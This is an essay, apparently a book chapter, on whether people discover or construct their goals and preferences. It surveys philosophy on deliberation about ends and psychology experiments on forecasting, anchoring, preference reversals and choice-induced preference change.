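Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued in *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998) that animals do not always pursue things in proportion to how much they like them. They measured liking by rats' facial movements. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding. But when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths, the rats' faces showed the usual liking. Electrically stimulating another part of the brain made rats eat eagerly without increasing the signs that they liked the food.

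Berridge uses "wanting", always in quotation marks, to mean the pull of a reward or a reminder of it. This pull is narrower than a considered goal and can conflict with one. In his and Robinson's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the brain systems behind "wanting" increasingly sensitive, while the drug gives no more pleasure than before and perhaps less.

A person can judge an outcome accurately and still not change what they do next. An addict may know from long experience that the drug no longer pleases him and pursue it anyway. Continued pursuit therefore does not prove that earlier outcomes were good. Facial reactions in rats, however, are an indirect measure of pleasure, and most people who keep chasing something disappointing are not addicts. They may expect the next one to be better.

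### Wrong forecasts and forgotten ones

Psychologists call predictions about one's own future feelings affective forecasts. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel, Wilson and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post. The researchers compared these forecasts with the happiness reported by former assistant professors whose tenure had already been decided. On a seven-point scale, the forecasts for the first five years averaged about 5.9 with tenure and 3.4 without it. Among people whose decision had come in the past five years, the averages were about 5.2 and 4.7, a difference that was not statistically significant.

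The researchers attribute this to a "psychological immune system". People find reasons to think that a bad result was for the best, and when they make forecasts they forget that they will do this. The study compared different people, so it cannot show how wrong any one forecaster was. The forecasters did not get the direction wrong, since those with tenure were, if anything, slightly happier. Someone who exaggerates how much better one outcome will be can still rank the two correctly, but the exaggeration matters when she decides how much to give up for the better one. An assistant professor who expects a gap of two and a half points may sacrifice evenings and friendships that she would not have given up for half a point.

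Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, found that people often fail to correct such errors partly because they misremember what they predicted. In five studies, people mispredicted how they would feel about such things as a Super Bowl loss, a presidential election, an important purchase and some candies, and afterwards remembered their predictions as more accurate than they had been. When they tried to recall their forecasts, they seem to have started from how they felt at the time of recall. People who misremembered more were less likely to adjust their next forecast, and reminding people of their actual predictions helped them learn.

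This matters for the dispute about hidden goals, because much of the evidence for them comes from what people say afterwards. If people revise their memory of a forecast to fit how they feel now, they may do the same with their memory of a goal. The contented tenant may sincerely say that she had always wanted a lively street, even if she hadn't. The studies tested memory for predicted feelings, not goals, so this is an extrapolation, but it is a good reason to prefer a note she made at the time to her later recollection.

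In the interview, Millgram suggests relying less on forecasts by first trying the parts of a big goal that might disappoint. The tenant could rent a cottage for a fortnight in November and drive to work from it. This would also help her judge the silence and the drive separately. She would learn less about things that take time, such as whether she would get used to the silence or make friends in the village.

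### Standards that fall to what is available

Even a person who forecasts well and remembers accurately may change what she accepts without learning anything about what she likes. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), argued that people lack the information and computing power to find the best of all their options, so they take one that is satisfactory. Someone selling a house, for example, may decide to accept any offer over $15,000. Simon called this threshold an aspiration level. It rises when experience shows that satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they prove hard to find.

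Suppose the tenant scores homes from 0 to 10 by how well they suit her, and at first refuses anything below 8. After weeks of viewings she has seen nothing above 6, so she lowers her minimum to 6 and takes a flat with that score. This is sensible, since more searching takes time and may turn up nothing. But her scores have not changed, and she would still prefer an 8. If her goal had been corrected, the scores themselves would be different, perhaps because she had lived in a home she scored 8 and found that it suited her worse than the flat. In both cases she takes the same flat and is content with it, so anyone who sees only her choice cannot tell whether she lowered her minimum or corrected her goal.

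One could offer the tenant a home she had scored 8, at the same rent and with the move paid for. Accepting it would show that she had only lowered her standard, while a refusal would mean that her ranking has probably changed, though not necessarily because she learned anything. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, and he might then refuse them even from a plate. He has never tasted them, so his new opinion comes from failing to get them. The tenant has lived in the silent house, and her unease there is at least evidence about silent houses. If other people had outbid her for every silent house she saw, and she now said that silence would bore her, her new opinion would come from failing to get one, like the fox's.

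## How vague goals become precise and new goals are acquired

The tenant could also change her goal without having been wrong about anything. When she asked for "somewhere quiet", she may not have decided, for example, whether daytime traffic matters, and she may now have to. Or she may join a choir because it meets across the road and come to care about singing, which had nothing to do with her request. In the first case she makes a vague goal precise, and in the second she acquires a new one. People usually work out what to do by starting from a goal, so it is hard to see what she could start from when her goal is vague or she doesn't have it yet.

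### Whether people deliberate about ends

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." In his examples, a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They take the end for granted and consider how to reach it. If Aristotle was right, the tenant can reason about how to find a quiet home, but not about what sort of quiet she wants.

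Aurel Kolnai contradicted him in the title of a 1962 paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends". Suppose the tenant could get her quiet either by moving to the country or by paying for triple glazing. Which works better is a factual question. She has to decide how much she cares about money and company, which are further ends. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* lists Kolnai among the philosophers who think that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, because working out what leads to what is ordinary theoretical reasoning. But weighing quiet against company is different from working out what counts as quiet, and she could weigh the two even if both ends were already definite.

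David Wiggins dealt with the second task in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975–76). He argued that the Greek phrase translated as "means" covers anything that contributes to an end, including things that are part of the end. Good company, for example, contributes to an enjoyable evening by being part of what is enjoyable about it. Wiggins pointed out that people often begin with a very vague description of what they want, such as an interesting holiday or a satisfying profession, and their main problem is to decide what would count as one. Until they decide, they have no definite end to find means to. If the means then turn out to be impossible, they may have to specify the end differently.

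This may be true of people but a bad reading of Aristotle. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, objects that if deciding what counts as the end is deliberation about things that contribute to it, "deliberation about the end" has no meaning of its own. Yet Aristotle distinguishes the two in several works. Cammack thinks he meant what he said and used "deliberate" narrowly, for practical matters within a person's own power. Nobody deliberates about the solstices, for example, and a Greek does not deliberate about the constitution of Scythia. On this reading, ends are also outside a person's power because they come from nature, which in human beings includes a role for language and politics. People can still reason about their ends, but Aristotle calls this searching, examining or defining when he does it himself.

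If ends come from nature, someone who works out what happiness consists in seems to be discovering something already settled, so at least one very general goal would be hidden. This would not help the tenant much. Cammack notes that Aristotle regarded most ends as means from the agent's point of view, so they remain open to deliberation, and human nature seems unlikely to settle whether a back bedroom on a busy street is quiet enough.

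### When one goal is a more precise version of another

Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) gives the fullest account of specification. He had to explain how making an end more precise differs from replacing it with another. In the section "Specifying ends", he starts from the idea that people's initial ends and norms are not "absolute", meaning that they need not apply to every possible act. The tenant can therefore qualify "live somewhere quiet" later without contradicting herself.

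Richardson sets three conditions, which Furlan restates in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*. The conditions compare the "absolute counterparts" of the two ends, which are the same ends read as if they had no exceptions.

1. Everything that satisfies the absolute counterpart of the new end must also satisfy that of the old one.
2. The new end must add substantive clauses, for example about where, when, how, why or by whom. Making an exception is not enough, and neither is a change of logical form, such as replacing "all" with "some".
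3. The added clauses must be relevant to the original end.

"A home where neither traffic nor neighbours can be heard" meets all three conditions. Any such home is quiet, and the new wording specifies which noises matter. "Somewhere lively" fails the first condition. "Somewhere quiet unless the rent is very low" fails the second because it only makes an exception, and "somewhere quiet with a red-haired landlord" fails the third.

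The flat where the tenant ended up is a harder case. Suppose her new goal is a home with a bedroom that is quiet at night, and the flat's living room is noisy with traffic all day. If "somewhere quiet" originally meant quiet in every room at every hour, the flat satisfies the new goal but not the old one, so she has replaced her goal. If it meant quiet wherever and whenever she needs it, she has made her original goal more specific. But if the original goal was indeterminate, the first condition doesn't determine which she has done.

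A weaker condition would require only that the new goal allow nothing that the old goal clearly excluded. The flat passes, because "somewhere quiet" did not clearly exclude it, while the bedroom above a nightclub still fails. This departs from Richardson's wording, but some such change seems necessary if his account is to cover goals that are unsettled rather than just briefly stated.

Furlan's more basic objection is that Richardson wants a specification both to keep the content of the original and to change it. In medical ethics, for example, one specification of the principle of respecting patients' autonomy tells doctors to respect the autonomy of competent patients by following their advance directives once they become incompetent. Furlan cannot see how the second principle can be both faithful to the first and different from it.

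The first condition partly answers this, because it requires only that whatever satisfies the new goal also satisfies the old one. If the tenant now wants somewhere quiet with neighbours close by, every home that satisfies her is still quiet, but the silent country house no longer qualifies. Richardson's talk of keeping faith with the original can obscure this change. A friend who had found her the country house could fairly complain that it was just what she had asked for.

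### Whether anything could count as a specification

Whether a person can, with enough ingenuity, present any outcome as what she meant depends on how much her original goal rules out. "Somewhere quiet" rules out a good deal. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, describes a goal that ruled out much less. During the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor spent around half a billion francs on Aramis, a planned transport system that would take each traveller to a chosen destination without changes or stops. Many commuters would say that somebody should build it, but nobody could have asked a supplier to bid on a part, because no one had yet decided what the system was. Very different machines could have matched the description, and a goal such as "a good life" rules out even less. Richardson's three conditions exclude very little for goals like these.

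He adds that a person should choose the specification that fits best with everything else she is trying to achieve. He proposed this in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, in reply to the worry that specifying is arbitrary. On this view, the tenant can have reasons for her choice even though no master goal dictates it. If she also wants to sleep well, see friends and get to work on time, a quiet bedroom in town fits those ends better than silence an hour's drive away.

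Richardson's *Moral Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why this kind of fitting together does not need a common scale. John Stuart Mill thought that people could rationally settle a conflict between two considerations only by appealing to some higher principle. John Rawls thought that they could sometimes revise a general principle to suit a particular judgement, and sometimes the reverse, until their commitments support one another. Richardson adds that people may revise even their standard of coherence, so the person deliberating makes the final judgement.

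This makes the method flexible but mistakes hard to identify. Suppose the tenant's wish for quiet conflicts with her wish for company. She can decide that quiet means quiet at night and stay in town, or that company means visitors at weekends and stay in the country. Either decision removes the conflict. Furlan objects that supporters of specification have no good way to compare rival specifications, and that they must already have decided which principle should give way. The tenant could even make her goals fit together better by ceasing to care about her friends, which hardly seems more rational.

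The objection counts against the claim that reasoning always leads from a vague goal to a single precise one. But the vague goal still limits the options, since both of the tenant's solutions exclude the nightclub. The main danger is that she will later reword her original goal to fit whatever she has now, which is another reason to trust a note made at the time over her memory.

In later work on morality, Richardson says explicitly that settling an open question can create a new fact. As Cruft (2023) summarises the process in *Moral powers and the moral community*, two people work out how to respect a right that one of them holds but whose content is indeterminate. Others accept their solution, and eventually the moral community ratifies it, which makes the content of the right determinate. A private goal needs no ratification, so the tenant can settle for herself what she means by "quiet".

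She will probably never settle it completely. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that rules are always somewhat "open-textured", so people need judgement to apply them however carefully they are drafted. Furlan uses this point against Richardson's hope that the right course will usually be obvious once people have specified their norms well enough. "Quiet at night" leaves open whether church bells at six in the morning are acceptable. The tenant can decide when she hears the bells, but a letting agent choosing a flat for her has to guess.

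### Problems that take shape as people try to solve them

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber claimed in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that planners face "wicked" problems, which cannot be fully stated until somebody tries to solve them. One of their examples is poverty. A planner who describes poverty as a shortage of income is already thinking of raising incomes. If she thinks that people are poor because they lack skills, she has a different problem and a different remedy. Each explanation leads to further ones, and nothing about poverty itself determines where she should stop. According to Rittel and Webber, planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, or decide that what they have is good enough.

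Unlike the tenant, a planner cannot easily give up one attempt and try another, because a new motorway changes the city even if it was a bad idea. So the argument that people must act to understand the problem is also a reason for caution about acting. Rittel and Webber argued from examples and did not measure how planners think. Their examples support a more modest conclusion than the slogan. A planner can say a lot about poverty in advance, even if she cannot say definitively what would count as solving it.

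In *Creativity in the Design Process* (2001), Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross studied how designers approach a smaller problem, a system for dealing with litter in Dutch trains. Nine experienced industrial designers each worked on it alone for about two and a half hours. They thought aloud while the researchers recorded them, a method known as a protocol study, and judges later assessed the designs for creativity and other qualities.

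The designers defined the problem while they were solving it. They explored part of the problem, found the beginnings of a solution, and used it to reconsider what the problem was. That led to further ideas, and they went back and forth until problem and solution matched. Dorst and Cross called this co-evolution, a term they took from earlier work on computer models of design. For example, designers realised that newspapers made up much of the litter and that passengers could dispose of them separately, which turned a problem about bins into one about sorting. Several designers thought this idea was a special find, although others in the study had it too.

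In the newspaper case, designers discovered that newspapers were already filling the bins. But nothing in the assignment required the system to separate them, so a designer who made this a requirement was deciding something the brief had left open. Both steps could later be described as "understanding the problem". The study shows that skilled people revise a goal while working on it, at least for one short task with nine participants. It does not show how often they find a requirement the client already had and how often they add one themselves. The designers were also working for somebody else, and people may revise their own goals differently.

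### Acting for a value one does not yet have

A person who specifies a goal starts with at least a vague version of it. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who start with less. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to value classical music. It still bores her, so to get through a symphony she may have to think about her grade or promise herself something nice to eat.

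The puzzle is what reason she has to listen. If her reason is the grade, she is pursuing the grade, and could have chosen an easier class. If her reason is the value of the music, she doesn't seem able to act on it, because she does not yet appreciate that value. These seem to be the only options. Either something she already values supports the project, and she is acquiring nothing fundamentally new, or nothing she values supports it, and her choice seems arbitrary.

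Callard answers that the student has a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she does not yet fully grasp. The reason combines something that can motivate her now, such as the grade, the treat or an admired teacher, with the value of music as she will understand it if she succeeds. She knows her present motive is inadequate. If she got the top grade and still found every symphony tedious, she would think she had failed.

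Aspiration therefore differs from specification in what sets the standard. When the tenant makes "quiet" more precise, her original goal limits what she may end up with. The music student, by contrast, expects to find her original idea of music naive. According to Callard, the later self understands what the effort was for, and the earlier self looks to the later one for guidance.

A simpler account does not require a special kind of reason. The student may already want to appreciate whatever is worth appreciating, and may believe her teachers when they say that music is, so her reason would come from an existing desire and their testimony. This probably fits some students. But a student can want to appreciate worthwhile things without knowing what to listen for in a symphony or when she has understood it, just as a shopper can want happiness without knowing what to buy.

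A more serious difficulty concerns the authority of the later self. A recruit to a cult may also begin with an inadequate grasp of its values, rely on an admired teacher and end up deeply grateful. If looking back with approval were enough to show that the pursuit was reasonable, his would be reasonable as well. Someone who wants to distinguish him from the music student has to say that music is worth valuing and the cult is not, or else find a fault in how the recruit came to change. Neither of these depends on what the later self believes. (Whether other people may set out to produce such a change in someone is a separate question.)

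### Activities that reveal their own point

In *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009), Talbot Brewer describes activities that a person comes to understand only by engaging in them, such as conversation, friendship, singing and philosophy. He calls these activities dialectical. He argues that a beginner already has a dim sense that there is something good in the activity. By trying to do it well, she gets a clearer idea of what is good about it, which changes what she counts as doing it well, and so on. An experienced singer can still be learning what a song requires.

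This weakens the puzzle about the music student, because she already has some idea of the value she is pursuing. A phrase or two may have caught her attention, and she can try to hear more of whatever attracted her. Brewer also rejects the assumption that every desire aims to bring about a state of affairs the person could describe in advance. Someone who loves a friend has no list of conditions that would fulfill the desire once the friendship met them. If he is right, the idea of a condition of satisfaction fits the wish for a flat better than the wish to sing.

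If the good that the beginner dimly senses was there before she noticed it, her progress is a kind of discovery. A sceptic could say that practice formed her taste and then made the results seem deep. Long practice at a slot machine can also make a person sensitive to things that an outsider doesn't notice. Learning to hear what is in the music may feel much the same as learning to like what one has heard many times. Brewer's account describes how a pursuit can guide itself, but people need some other evidence that it is guiding them towards anything good.

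The account also seems to work badly for pursuits that offer no early glimpse of their value. For example, many people get nothing from their first months of learning an instrument.

### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

Sometimes a person doesn't have even a vague goal to start from. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that certain experiences teach a person something she could not have learned in any other way, and also change what she cares about. Her best-known examples are becoming a vampire and having a first child. According to decision theory, a person should estimate how good each outcome would be for her, weight it by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Paul objects that someone who has never had a child cannot know what having her particular child will be like for her, so she cannot assign that outcome a value by imagining it.

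Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience for the sake of revelation, to find out what the new life and their new preferences will be like. Others may decline because they do not want to find out. Either way, they have a reason they can act on now. But wanting to find out seems a weak reason to have a child, and it does not help anyone choose which unknown life to try.

Other philosophers have replied that not knowing a value is just one more kind of uncertainty. Richard Pettigrew proposed that a person can assign probabilities to the values an outcome might have for her. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance she would rate parenthood at 8 and a 40 per cent chance she would rate it at 3. Its expected value is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. If she rates her present life at 5, she should have the child. She can base the probabilities on reports from parents who are similar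 to her.

Paul thinks that a person who decides this way gives up something important, because she lets data about strangers replace her own view of her future. That is a real loss, though people accept it when they follow medical advice. A deeper problem with the calculation is that the 8 is a rating by the person she would become, and having the child would help to produce that rating. If later approval settled the matter, she would have an equally good reason to take a pill that made her delighted with any life. Pettigrew's method can handle her ignorance of what she will value, but it needs a further rule for how much weight to give her current values.

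Callard objects to the way Paul sets up the choice, because people seldom become parents in a single leap from ignorance. They may look after other people's children, talk for years with a partner and gradually begin to see themselves as parents. Like the trial fortnight in a country cottage, this gives them some idea of what they are choosing. They still choose partly in ignorance, since caring for a niece at weekends may be a poor guide to having a child of one's own.

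### Acting before one has a goal

The organisation theorist James March thought that people should sometimes act without waiting for a reason. In *The Technology of Foolishness* (1971), he observed that theories of choice assume that purposes come first and that people should be consistent and calculate which actions serve their purposes. Yet people and organisations develop their purposes partly through what they do. If they act only on goals they already have, they are unlikely to find better ones.

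March's remedy was play, meaning a deliberate, temporary relaxation of the usual rules. He recommended treating goals as hypotheses, much as Dewey treated ends-in-view, and allowing some inconsistency while a person moves from one set of values to another. The tenant who joins a choir because it meets across the road acts in this spirit if she doesn't insist on knowing beforehand what singing will do for her.

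Young children at play seem to invent goals on the spot and then pursue them sensibly. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) discusses experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz with four- and five-year-olds. Pencils hung on a wall, some within easy reach and others high enough that a child had to jump. When an adult asked for a pencil, most children took an easy one, but children who were invited to play were more willing to make the task harder for themselves. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes related tasks in which children at play added unnecessary steps, such as following a pattern on the floor. The experiments show that people can adopt goals that serve no obvious purpose, but not that these goals were better than the ones the children had before.

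March's proposal does not seem to come before all goals, since someone who plays in order to develop more interesting purposes already has a purpose, though a very general one. This hardly undermines his advice, because the general purpose does not tell her what to try. But the advice does not tell her either, which is its main weakness. Joining a choir and joining a gambling syndicate are equally good ways to stop being consistent. When the play ends, she also has to judge the results, either by the old values she had suspended or by new ones that the play may have produced.

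### Computational models of choosing a goal

Psychologists who build mathematical models of learning face a similar circularity. They usually give the learner a reward function and study how it learns to act well. Molinaro and Collins review evidence that the reward depends on the goal. For example, a runner's satisfaction after a marathon depends on the time she aimed to beat. They propose that people choose goals as they choose other things, by comparing how valuable each would be. But they admit that if goals determine what a person finds valuable, "the theory can become somewhat circular".

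Molinaro and Collins suggest several sources of value that do not depend on the goal being considered. Some goals serve bodily needs, directly or through a chain of predictions. A person can also return to goals at which she has succeeded before, or copy other people's. Someone may decide to become a doctor because of the salary, or because she has watched others choose the same career. Needs and past success give the process a starting point. Copying explains how one person gets a goal, but the first person to value it must have got it in some other way. Molinaro and Collins add that the circle may be a fact about people as well as a fault in the theory. It could help explain habits and addictions, in which pursuing something sustains its apparent value.

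The circle may also include perception. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that a goal determines which experiences a person treats as the same. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route there as equivalent. If she also wants coffee, she has to distinguish routes that pass her favourite café from those that don't. Similarly, the music student may treat dull symphonies as much alike until she cares about their differences. Because the framework defines a goal as a preference ordering over possible experiences, it describes what changes once a person has a new goal but does not explain how she got it.

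Gershman tries to get out of the circle by giving the learner a second, higher-level objective for choosing goals. It measures how much better a pursuit will go than the learner expects:

U = V − V̂

Here V is the average reward the learner would actually get by pursuing a goal, with later rewards counting for less, and V̂ is its current estimate of V. If V̂ is 0.2 and V is 0.7, U is 0.5 and the goal is attractive. Once the learner has mastered the goal and V̂ has risen to 0.7, U is zero and the learner moves on to something else. It also gains nothing by rating every outcome highly, because its expectations would rise along with its rewards.

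This suits puzzles better than music, since people who have learned to love a symphony want to hear it again. Gershman therefore considers a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the reward counts apart from the surprise. When α is one half, the mastered goal in the example keeps a value of 0.35 instead of falling to zero.

The learner still has to predict which goals will go better than it expects. If it could predict this exactly, it would already have corrected its expectations, so it has to rely on indirect signs, such as recent progress on similar tasks. The model also provides little basis for judging which goals are worth having. In the version Gershman works through, every goal gives a reward of 1 when the learner reaches it, so the learner compares goals only by how soon and how reliably it can reach them and by how far that exceeds its estimate. Gershman,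 not the learner, chose the higher-level objective, and he chose it because it leads to wide and efficient exploration, which is a standard from outside the model.

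## Experiments on whether people discover or construct preferences

Models such as Gershman's describe how a learner could acquire new goals, but they aren't evidence about whether people's preferences are settled before they choose. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on this question since the 1950s. An experimenter can't restart one person's life from a different first experience, but can divide many people at random into groups, give each group a different question or first experience, and compare the preferences they end up with.

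### What each hypothesis predicts

Groups asked the same question in different ways may at first make different choices. These differences should shrink as people learn if they are discovering their preferences, but could persist however much experience they have if they are constructing them.

Neither result alone would settle the matter. People who start with espresso and people who start with milky coffee may all end up liking coffee only because drinking it daily gave them the same new taste. Two people with identical fixed tastes can also settle on different things if one never tries what she would have liked best.

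An experiment is more informative if the starting cue gives people no information about the goods, so that they have no good reason to be influenced by it. Testing whether the cue still has an effect once people know the goods well also helps.

### Bets that people choose one way and price the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared two ways of asking people about the same bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The two bets have almost the same average value, $3.95 for the safer one and $3.94 for the riskier one.

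People often chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one when they priced each separately. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

Someone with a single ordering of the bets should put a higher price on the one she would choose. Slovic reviewed these findings and many others in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). He argued that people often have no ready answer and work one out by a method that depends on the question. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one focus mostly on the amounts they could win. When they choose between bets, they give more weight to the chance of winning.

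A defender of settled preferences can reply that only the prices were wrong. Perhaps the students did prefer the safer bet, but when they priced the other one, they started from $16 and did not come down far enough. The experiment cannot rule this out, because it shows only that the students' choices and prices were inconsistent, and one of the two could still reflect a settled preference.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) traded with participants on the terms the participants had stated, so anyone who was inconsistent lost money in every round. Most people soon stopped reversing their preferences. But a person can become consistent by changing either of two conflicting answers, so her consistency doesn't show that she has found what she preferred all along.

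### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported six experiments on whether an irrelevant number can affect what people think something is worth. In one, 55 business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. For each of six products, they said whether they would pay that price, and then stated the most they would pay. The 20% of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest offered $16.

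Yet nearly all of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one. The arbitrary number affected how high their prices were overall, and they then priced the products sensibly relative to one another. An observer who saw only the relative prices would think that they came from stable preferences.

In other experiments in the series, participants heard a sample of an unpleasant noise, considered whether they would listen again for a particular sum, and then said how much they would want for hearing sounds of various lengths. Those who first considered 50 cents asked for more than those who first considered 10 cents, and the gap remained after they had listened several times. Ariely and colleagues concluded that experience with a good does not reduce the effect. This directly challenges the discovery hypothesis, since the listeners had enough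 experience to learn how unpleasant the noise was.

Later experiments found much weaker effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) used the same procedure and found very little influence with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the noise experiment and also found a much smaller effect than the original. The influence of an arbitrary number is therefore probably real in some settings, but we can't assume it is as large as it was for the keyboard.

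Even a large effect would be compatible with people having partly settled preferences. A student might be sure that the keyboard was worth between $10 and $60 to him but have no view about where in that range. If the number from his identity card pushed him towards one end, he was making a vague valuation precise within its original limits, which is closer to specification than to construction. He might also know exactly how much he liked the keyboard but not know how to express that in dollars.

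The same three researchers later asked whether people know if an experience is good or bad. Their paper *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* takes its title from the boy who persuades his friends that whitewashing a fence is a treat. The researchers asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear a professor read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them $2. When both groups were told that the reading would be free, about a third of the first group wanted to attend, compared with fewer than a tenth of the second.

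In the poetry experiment, the question itself gave the students some information. A professor who proposes to charge for a reading presumably thinks it is worth something, and one who offers to pay his audience probably expects them not to enjoy it. A student with settled tastes in poetry could reasonably use that as a clue about a reading he had not yet heard. To tell whether the students differed in their tastes or only in their expectations, an experimenter would need to have them attend the reading.

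### Whether choosing a thing makes people like it more

If people construct their preferences, they might do so partly by choosing. Jack Brehm tested this in 1956 by asking 225 women students to rate household appliances, letting each choose one of two as a gift, and then having them rate the appliances again. The students tended to rate the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives.

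They usually explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Someone who picks the toaster over the coffee maker has given up a good coffee maker, and she can feel better by deciding it wasn't so good. If this is right, the tenant might become fonder of her flat just because she chose it, and her contentment would be even weaker evidence of what she wanted beforehand.

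In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that Brehm's method can show a change in preferences when none occurred. Rankings measure preferences imperfectly, and a choice provides more information about the same preferences. Sorting people by what they chose therefore also partly sorts them by what they already preferred.

Suppose that 100 people rank some art prints, and all of them put print A two places above print B. These rankings contain small errors, and in fact 75 of the people prefer A by four places and 25 prefer B by four places. Each person then chooses the print she really prefers and, with her preferences unchanged, ranks all the prints again, this time without error.

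| | 75 people who choose A | 25 people who choose B |
|---|---|---|
| First ranking | A is 2 places above B | A is 2 places above B |
| Second ranking | A is 4 places above B | B is 4 places above A |
| Gain of the chosen print over the other | 2 places | 6 places |

The average gain for the chosen print is (75 × 2 + 25 × 6) ÷ 100 = 3 places. A researcher who compared this with zero would conclude that choosing had changed people's preferences.

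Adding a control group that makes no choice does not necessarily help. Researchers who used one often left out participants who chose the lower-ranked item, about a quarter of the total on average. In the example, they would keep only the 75 people who chose A, for whom A gained two places. In a control group of 100 similar people, A would on average stay two places above B, because the 25 who preferred B would still be included. The apparent gain of two places would come entirely from leaving out the people who chose B in the first group.

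Chen and Risen found a similar mistake in an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) on four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. For example, a child who seems to like three fruits equally might choose an apple over a banana, and then have to choose between the banana and a cherry. The experimenters expected her to pick the banana half the time unless rejecting it had made her like it less. But if she likes some of the fruits even slightly more than others, her first choice leaves three possible orders of preference: apple, banana, cherry; apple, cherry, banana; and cherry, apple, banana. The banana ranks above the cherry in only one of them, so she should pick it about a third of the time without any change in her preferences. The children picked the rejected item 37 per cent of the time.

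Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the standard method will find spreading whenever rankings are imperfect and preferences guide choices. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), showed that the theorem is false as stated, although a version of it holds in a particular case. For example, if everyone in the example above really preferred A by only one place, everyone would choose A, and its lead would shrink from two places to one. The method can therefore understate a change as well as show one that didn't happen. Even so, one realistic example is enough to show that the old experiments' results are ambiguous.

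Chen and Risen measured the problem by asking 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose afterwards. The chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one among students who chose first and 1.75 among those who chose last, although a choice they hadn't yet made could not have caused the second gain. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

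In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they chose. The gain was 1.94 places for those who chose first and 0.94 for those who chose last, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). So about half of the apparent effect came from the method, and it was unclear whether the rest was real. Anyone who infers a change of mind from repeated judgements faces the same problem, including engineers who train AI models on people's ratings.

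### What happened when researchers removed the flaw

Other researchers ran many experiments designed to avoid the flaw. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 of them, with 2,191 participants, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no sign that journals' preference for positive results explained it. The difference in Chen and Risen's second experiment works out to about 0.38 standard deviations, so that experiment was probably too small to establish an effect of this size.

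The choice therefore seems to have some effect, but the effect might include learning. A person deciding between two prints looks at them more closely than she did when ranking fifteen, and may notice that one has an ugly frame or a beautiful sky. Chen and Risen left open whether any remaining change came from dissonance, learning or drift.

Blind choices exclude this kind of learning, because people choose before they have properly seen the options. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which participants thought they were choosing subliminally between two options. The options were really dummies, so choosing could not have taught participants anything about them. Participants later gave a higher rating to the option they had supposedly chosen, but only if they believed that they, and not a computer, had made the choice. This result is not entirely secure, because in *Relation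 between choice-induced preference change and depression* (2017), 44 people made blind choices between images of landscapes and showed no change in preference. However, a study that small could easily miss a small effect.

Economists have doubted that such effects matter when people choose for money. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) first had people choose between two lotteries, one of which was obviously better. Half the participants saw a target lottery paired with a worse one, so they chose the target, while the other half saw it paired with a better one and rejected it. Everyone then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Participants repeated this for eight targets, and their choices affected how much they were paid.

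If choosing something makes people like it, participants who had chosen the targets should later have picked them more often than those who had rejected them. Among the 586 participants who always took the obviously better lottery in the first stage, those who had chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. The researchers designed the study to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a little smaller than the average of 0.26 that *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) found in earlier psychological experiments.

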